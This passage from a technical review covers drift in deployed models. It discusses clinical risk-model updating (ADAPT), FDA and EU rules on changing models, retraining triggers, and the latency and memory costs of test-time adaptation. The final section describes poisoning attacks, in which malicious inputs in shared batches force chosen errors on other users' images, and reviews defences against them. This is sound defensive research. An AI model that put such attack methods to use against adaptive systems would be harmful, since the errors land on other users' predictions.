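Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 9.7% showed a shift across the whole population. In 93.0%, the newer model was better for at least one subgroup.

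The second figure probably overstates the problem. To find a subgroup, the researchers trained a third model, using both the inputs and the outcome, to recognise patients on whom the old model had a larger error than the new one. Suppose the old model gives a type of patient a 10% risk and the new one gives 12%. The new model will have the smaller error on every such patient who has the outcome, even if the difference between the models is due to chance. Testing on separate patients does not remove this effect, because the outcome still helps define the subgroup.

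A subgroup defined this way can still help explain a real change. For example, if cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, the old model may miss newly detected cancers in people aged 45 to 50. But a hospital cannot use the outcome to decide which model to trust for a new patient.

The 9.7% figure is more useful for planning updates because it suggests that replacing every model after one year would often bring little measurable benefit. It does not show how many models would need replacing after five years, because small yearly losses can add up.

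### ADAPT: training for future drift

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to make each trained model last longer. Their method, ADAPT, produces a model that then stays frozen:

1. It fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year. In the main study these are regression models, each described by a list of coefficients $\beta$.
2. It considers weighted averages of these coefficients as possible future models, and keeps those that still predict well on current patients set aside for this check. These form a set $C$.
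3. It chooses the coefficients whose worst performance across that set is as good as possible:

$$\beta_{\text{ADAPT}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\,\max_{b \in C} L(\beta; b),$$

where $L(\beta; b)$ is the loss of model $\beta$ if future patients follow model $b$. An approximation around the current model reduces this to a single calculation.

Suppose a risk factor had a coefficient of 0.4 in 2010, 0.8 in 2015 and 1.0 now. Weighted averages of these values range from 0.4 to 1.0, and the check on current patients might narrow that range to 0.7 to 1.0. ADAPT therefore covers a fall back toward earlier values but not a rise to 1.3, because no weighted average of these values can exceed 1.0.

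Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The models predicted suicide attempts in the year after a randomly chosen visit. The data covered the pandemic and a change in the diagnostic coding system.

The loss in the table is the gap in AUC between an old model and one trained on the test year, as a share of the newer model's improvement over guessing. TransGLM uses information from similar past years. Maximin also optimizes for the worst case, but it doesn't first discard models that predict current patients badly.

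| Method | AUC, trained and tested on the same year | AUC in 2020, trained on earlier years | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | not given | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

ADAPT had the highest AUC in both tests. Maximin's AUC fell least over eight years, but it was the least accurate method to begin with, so its small loss is not a reason to choose it. If a fresh model had an AUC of 0.88, AUC would fall over eight years by about 0.03 with ADAPT and 0.05 with the pooled model.

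ADAPT also outperformed pooling at another health system. Models trained earlier in Massachusetts averaged 0.800 with ADAPT and 0.771 with pooling when tested on Duke University's 2020 patients.

These results concern only how well the models rank patients by risk. To balance the data, Xiong and colleagues kept all the suicide attempts but only 20 other patients for each one, so attempts are far more common in their data than in practice. A hospital that acts on a risk threshold would have to correct the predicted probabilities first. ADAPT also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, and the researchers acknowledge that an unprecedented event would require other measures.

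### Late outcomes and treated patients

The same-year AUCs come from models that nobody could have used that year, because each patient's outcome takes a year to observe. The outcome for a patient seen in December 2020 is complete only in December 2021. A model trained on all the 2020 patients could be deployed in January 2022 at the earliest, when its training data would be one to two years old. For this task, the two-year loss is a better guide to performance at launch than the same-year AUC.

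Waiting does not solve every problem, because staff may have acted on the model's predictions in the meantime. Suppose a type of patient has a 30% risk of dying without extra treatment. The model identifies these patients, staff treat them all, and their risk falls to 15%. A new model trained on these records will predict a 15% risk for such patients. If the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, it will stop treating them, and their risk will return to 30%.

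The new model is correct about patients who receive the treatment, but the hospital needs to know what would happen to them without treatment. Recording who received treatment, and why, can help developers estimate this. But if staff treat every high-risk patient, the records contain no similar untreated patients, and withholding an effective treatment to create a comparison group would usually be unethical.

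Unsupervised adaptation has no outcomes at all, so it cannot distinguish a model that has become wrong from one whose warnings are preventing deaths.

### What the FDA permits

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

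FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for AI software. The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in 2025, and its summary of the newer version lists the same parts.

The 2024 text explicitly includes continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. It allows updates at any frequency, from less than once a year to continuously, and allows versions to differ between hospitals. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far the model can change and encourages them to discuss their plans with the agency early.

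Each planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and the guidance recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version, using test data kept separate from training. If a version fails the agreed criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record it and withhold the update. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

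Tent would be hard to fit into such a plan, though the guidance does not rule it out. The software would have to test a new version automatically after every batch. It could test on stored labelled cases, but these come from earlier patients and may not show whether the update helps current ones. A plan to retrain once a year on confirmed outcomes would be easier to justify.

These rules do not cover every hospital model. US law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and it does not analyse medical images or certain signals. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026). A hospital may therefore be free to update some risk scores without the agency's approval, but it would still have to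 check whether the updates were safe.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the possibility of continuous adjustment after deployment as a source of risk. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

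### The EU and aviation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. A high-risk system, which includes many AI medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment before sale. It needs another assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act, or a change to its intended purpose.

Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The hospital that stops treating high-risk patients shows how such a feedback loop can cause harm.

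Under the 2024 text, these requirements would apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

Aviation guidance has been more restrictive. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. It does not ban learning during operation, but a company seeking approval for a system that learns in flight cannot rely on this guidance to show that the system is safe. The company could still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new fixed version.

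### Scheduled retraining

The usual alternative to continuous adaptation is to collect outcomes, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) describes manual systems, which update models infrequently and often lack continuous monitoring, and automated systems, which retrain models when triggered. Automation makes updates faster, but the hospital must continuously monitor and validate both the data and the models.

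The trigger for updating a model can be a date, a certain number of new cases, or evidence of drift. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to name their triggers in the change control plan. A fixed schedule is simple but, like RDumb's fixed reset interval, doesn't depend on how well the model is doing. A trigger based on accuracy responds to actual errors, but needs enough outcomes to measure them.

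This evidence can accumulate slowly. The sepsis data from Boston include roughly 760 cases from 2017 to 2019, or about 250 a year. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, the standard error of the estimated AUC would be about 0.02 with a year of such data and about 0.04 with three months. If the hospital retrained whenever the quarterly AUC fell by 0.03, about one check in five would trigger retraining by chance alone. The sequential tests described earlier can limit false alarms over repeated checks, but each quarter would still have too few cases for a precise estimate.

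Comparing predicted and observed totals can reveal some problems sooner. If a model predicts 63 sepsis cases in a quarter, the observed number will typically differ by about 8 by chance alone. A total of 95 would be strong evidence that the predicted risks are too low, even if the AUC has not changed. In that case, the hospital may only need to recalibrate the probabilities, which takes much less data than training a new model.

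Retraining can be expensive because, as Xiong and colleagues note, it requires experts to label new cases, computing and regulatory work. A change control plan reduces the need for repeated applications, but the manufacturer still has to test every version. ADAPT could make updates less frequent. It needs only the coefficients from past years, so a hospital can use it without sharing old patient records.

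The main advantage of retraining over unsupervised adaptation is that it uses outcomes, which can reveal concept drift. The model also stays locked between updates, and the hospital can return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. The disadvantage is that the hospital has to wait for outcomes. In Boston, even yearly retraining failed after the record system changed, while mapping the codes solved most of the problem without that delay.

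Some changes happen too fast for retraining and are too poorly understood for automatic adaptation. In April 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients at the University of Michigan Hospital, and a sepsis model began to produce spurious alerts. The hospital had to switch the model off, as Ji and colleagues recount.

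## Time limits, limited hardware and poisoned inputs

An operator may have practical reasons to leave a model frozen even where the rules allow it to adapt and the updates would make it more accurate. Updates take time and memory, and they can let one user's inputs change the predictions that other users receive.

### What a backward pass costs

A frozen network makes a prediction in one forward pass and can discard most activations once later layers have used them. Tent also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each scale and shift affected the entropy. This calculation uses the activations from the forward pass, so the network has to keep them until the backward pass is finished.

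*FoCTTA* (2025) estimates the memory needed as

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl(m(\theta_l) + B\,m(a_l)\bigr),$$

where $m(\theta_l)$ is the memory for layer $l$'s weights, $m(a_l)$ is the memory for its activations from one image, and $B$ is the batch size. If the weights take up 100 megabytes and the activations 20 megabytes per image, adapting on a batch of 64 takes 1,380 megabytes. Tent changes few parameters, but this saves little memory because the layers it adjusts are spread throughout the network. A smaller batch would help, at the price of noisier batch statistics. *SURGEON* (2025) instead reduces the amount of activation data that the network stores.

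*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that taking several gradient steps on a batch takes more time but no more memory than taking one, because each step can free its activations before the next begins.

### Accuracy when late answers count for less

Most of the experiments described so far set no time limit on the methods. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) timed nine methods on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet-C images, using a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and a desktop graphics card, then scored them under several kinds of time pressure.

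In one test, a new batch arrives at a fixed interval whether or not the system is ready. The system can hold one waiting batch, and any batch it misses scores zero. In another, the system answers every batch, but an answer loses value as the wait grows. Its accuracy is multiplied by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the frozen model's response time (about 40 milliseconds), $d$ is the extra wait, and $T$ is the response time at which an answer loses half its value.

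The table gives the resulting scores in percent for the frozen model and seven of the methods. AdaBN uses batch statistics without gradient steps. NEO keeps a running average of the features that enter the last layer and subtracts it from them. CMF takes gradient steps but keeps pulling the weights back towards the source model's.

| Method | Milliseconds per batch | No time limit | New batch every 80 ms | New batch every 40 ms | Value halves at 200 ms | Value halves at 50 ms |
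|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| AdaBN | 41.1 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 16.6 | 31.6 | 6.5 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 18.7 | 35.5 | 7.2 |
| DeYO | 129.7 | 48.8 | 29.4 | 14.3 | 31.1 | 4.9 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 23.9 | 11.5 | 28.1 | 3.8 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 16.6 | 7.8 | 22.4 | 2.7 |

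When a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds, Tent produced predictions for only 41% of the batches. It classified 40.3% of the images in those batches correctly, which gives its score of 16.6%. To match the frozen model, it would have needed 44% accuracy on those batches.

CMF had the highest accuracy on ten of the 15 corruption types when time was unlimited. With a time limit, it came first in only 29 of 240 tests and scored below the frozen model in 79. ETA came first in 103 of the same tests, though it never did so without a time limit.

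Nearly all of Tent's delay comes after the prediction. Tent returns its answer after 41 milliseconds, then takes another 56 to update, which holds up the next batch. The test in which answers lose value assumes that users submit the next batch immediately, so the whole update counts against Tent. If users paused for a tenth of a second between batches, Tent could finish its update in the gap. When batches arrived every 113 milliseconds, Tent's score was the same as with no time limit.

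A spare frozen model can also reduce the penalty for slow adaptation. In an earlier protocol by Alfarra and colleagues (2024), a second model makes predictions for any batch that arrives while the first is adapting, so a slow method adapts on fewer batches but every batch still gets a prediction. Sreeram and colleagues left out the second model because small devices often cannot run two models at once.

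The frozen model did not come first in any of the 240 tests. NEO beat it on every corruption type while adding almost no time, so these results are evidence against taking gradient steps under tight deadlines, but much weaker evidence against adaptation in general. However, the researchers shuffled the images and reset each method before every new corruption type. AdaBN's good scores therefore do not apply to streams sorted by class or pictures of new products, where batch statistics did badly.

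### Adapting for a while, then freezing

Some systems have a limited total time for adaptation. In a third test, Sreeram and colleagues let each method adapt until it reached a time limit, then froze it for the remaining images. With a limit of one second per corruption type, Tent adapted on 18 of 781 batches. After that, its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes.

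The main problem was the normalisation statistics, not the gradient steps. Tent and most of the other gradient methods had discarded the statistics from training and had not yet seen enough data to estimate usable replacements. SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT that kept the original statistics, scored 32.2% in the same time. With eight seconds, Tent reached 40.6% and ETA 46.9%. A developer who plans to freeze an adapted model therefore has to decide which statistics to freeze with it.

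Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, argue that phones and cameras should adapt when they have power and data to spare and stay frozen in between. They measured the resources that adaptation used on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4B and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, rather than on phones.

Adaptation helped much more when there was more data. A frozen ResNet-26 classified 26.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise. SHOT raised this to 37.1% after adapting on 128 unlabelled images and to about 74% after 8,192. Tent gave no improvement with 512 images or fewer, and reached 46% with 8,192. A security camera can collect thousands of images in a day, but a phone's owner may take months to do so.

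More adaptation data did not always help. With a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when the number of images rose from 4,096 to 8,192. Testing on the adaptation images also exaggerates the benefit. After adapting on 128 images, SHOT scored 45.3% on those images, eight points higher than on the full test set.

SHOT worked fairly well when the adaptation data lacked some classes. After adapting on images from only two of the ten classes, it correctly classified 57.4% of images from all ten. But when the adaptation data mixed several types of corruption, no method gave a significant improvement, and SHOT usually did worse than the frozen model. SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% when each image had one corruption to 39.1% when each had three.

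On the Raspberry Pi, peak memory use was 8% higher with SHOT and 5% higher with T3A than without adaptation. These increases are small, although Danilowski and colleagues describe the memory demands of most methods as significant. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so their activations take up little memory compared with the weights and the software. Full-size photographs could need far more memory.

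### How one user's inputs can affect another's predictions

A misleading image sent to a frozen classifier does not change the predictions for other users. If the classifier adapts at test time, the image can change them, because batch statistics make each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, and gradient updates carry an image's influence into later batches. An attacker who can submit inputs may therefore be able to cause errors on other users' images, which is known as poisoning.

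Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, gave the first strong demonstration that malicious inputs can change a model's predictions for other inputs in the same batch. They tested six adaptation methods on moderately corrupted ImageNet-C images in batches of 200. Ten malicious images in a batch made the model give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen, untouched image at least 92.8% of the time. When the aim was instead to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the untouched images from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods reported. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with ten malicious images succeeding only about a quarter of the time and 40 succeeding at least 83% of the time.

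The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current weights and could read the other users' images in the batch. A malicious insider might have such access, but an ordinary customer of an online service would not.

### A more realistic attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker with less knowledge and access. The attacker knows the model's initial weights, as when a company deploys a public model, but not its current weights. The attacker also cannot see other people's inputs and must submit malicious images while ordinary users are submitting their own images.

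The table shows error rates in percent on the ordinary users' images. The first figure in each pair is the error without an attack, and the second is the highest error from any tested attack when malicious inputs arrived evenly over time. ROID, like CoTTA, uses averaged weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
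| EATA | 18.0 → 45.2 | 32.2 → 47.3 | not reported |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. This is true of CoTTA and ROID, which beat the frozen model on all three data sets even under attack, but not of Tent on the CIFAR sets. EATA lost its whole advantage over the frozen model under attack.

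Much of the difference from the earlier result comes from the attacker's access. When Su and colleagues adapted the 2023 attack to their rules, it raised Tent's error on ImageNet-C by only 4 points, compared with 30 in the original study. The two studies also differed in how corrupted the images were and how much the attacker could alter them, so access may not explain the whole difference. Knowing the exact current weights seems to help the attacker little. In a further test on CIFAR-10-C, this knowledge raised the average error from 42.0% to 45.5% for one attack and barely changed it for another. Seeing other users' inputs was probably the larger advantage.

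Later work has shown that attackers with little access can still do harm. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that needs neither the model's weights nor anyone else's data, although it aims only to make the model collapse on one or more classes. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where many devices personalise a shared model.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tests an attacker with about as little access as the one in Su and colleagues' work, but a narrower goal. The attack had to cause a chosen error only on images with a particular mark and leave other predictions mostly unchanged. It succeeded on 67% to 97% of the marked images across Tent, EATA, SAR and two other methods. An attack can therefore reliably cause errors on a few selected inputs even when the average error under attack is low, as in the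 table above. Such an attack would also be hard to detect without labels, because the overall mix of predictions barely changes.

### Defences

Filtering out uncertain predictions, as EATA does, gives limited protection because an attacker can craft images that the model classifies confidently. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made 20% of each batch malicious and found that at least 15% of the images that passed such filters were malicious.

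Park and colleagues' own defence replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. Suppose four ordinary images produce activations of 9, 10, 10 and 11, and a malicious one produces 60. The malicious image raises the mean from 10 to 20, but the median stays at 10. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as these are the majority. The defence still computes the variance as an average of squared distances, so an extreme value can distort it. Using a median-based measure of spread instead gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy. The attack on marked images still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median defence.

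Wu and colleagues mixed batch statistics with stored statistics, much as AR-TTA does, and used only the stored ones in some later layers. This cut the attack's success by about half with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker with more malicious images could still succeed.

Slower, more careful learning works better against attacks that aim to raise the overall error. On CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues' two attacks raised the error of plain entropy minimisation to 54% and 74%. With a strict entropy filter, averaged weights and training on altered copies of each image, the error was about 20% under either attack. Averaged weights also cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack brought the rate back up to 41%.

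An operator can also prevent users from influencing one another. MEMO does this by resetting after every image, but it is very slow. *LeanTTA* (2025) also treats each input separately, but it only adjusts the original normalisation statistics and needs no backward pass. Giving each customer a separate adapted copy would work too, but it would use more memory and leave each copy with less data to learn from.

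Freezing the weights closes this route only if users share nothing else that changes. A fixed-weight model whose users share a memory of recent cases could still pass one user's false data on to another. Even a fully frozen model is vulnerable to ordinary adversarial inputs, such as images that an attacker has altered so that the model misclassifies them. Someone may also have tampered with the training data before the developer froze the model.
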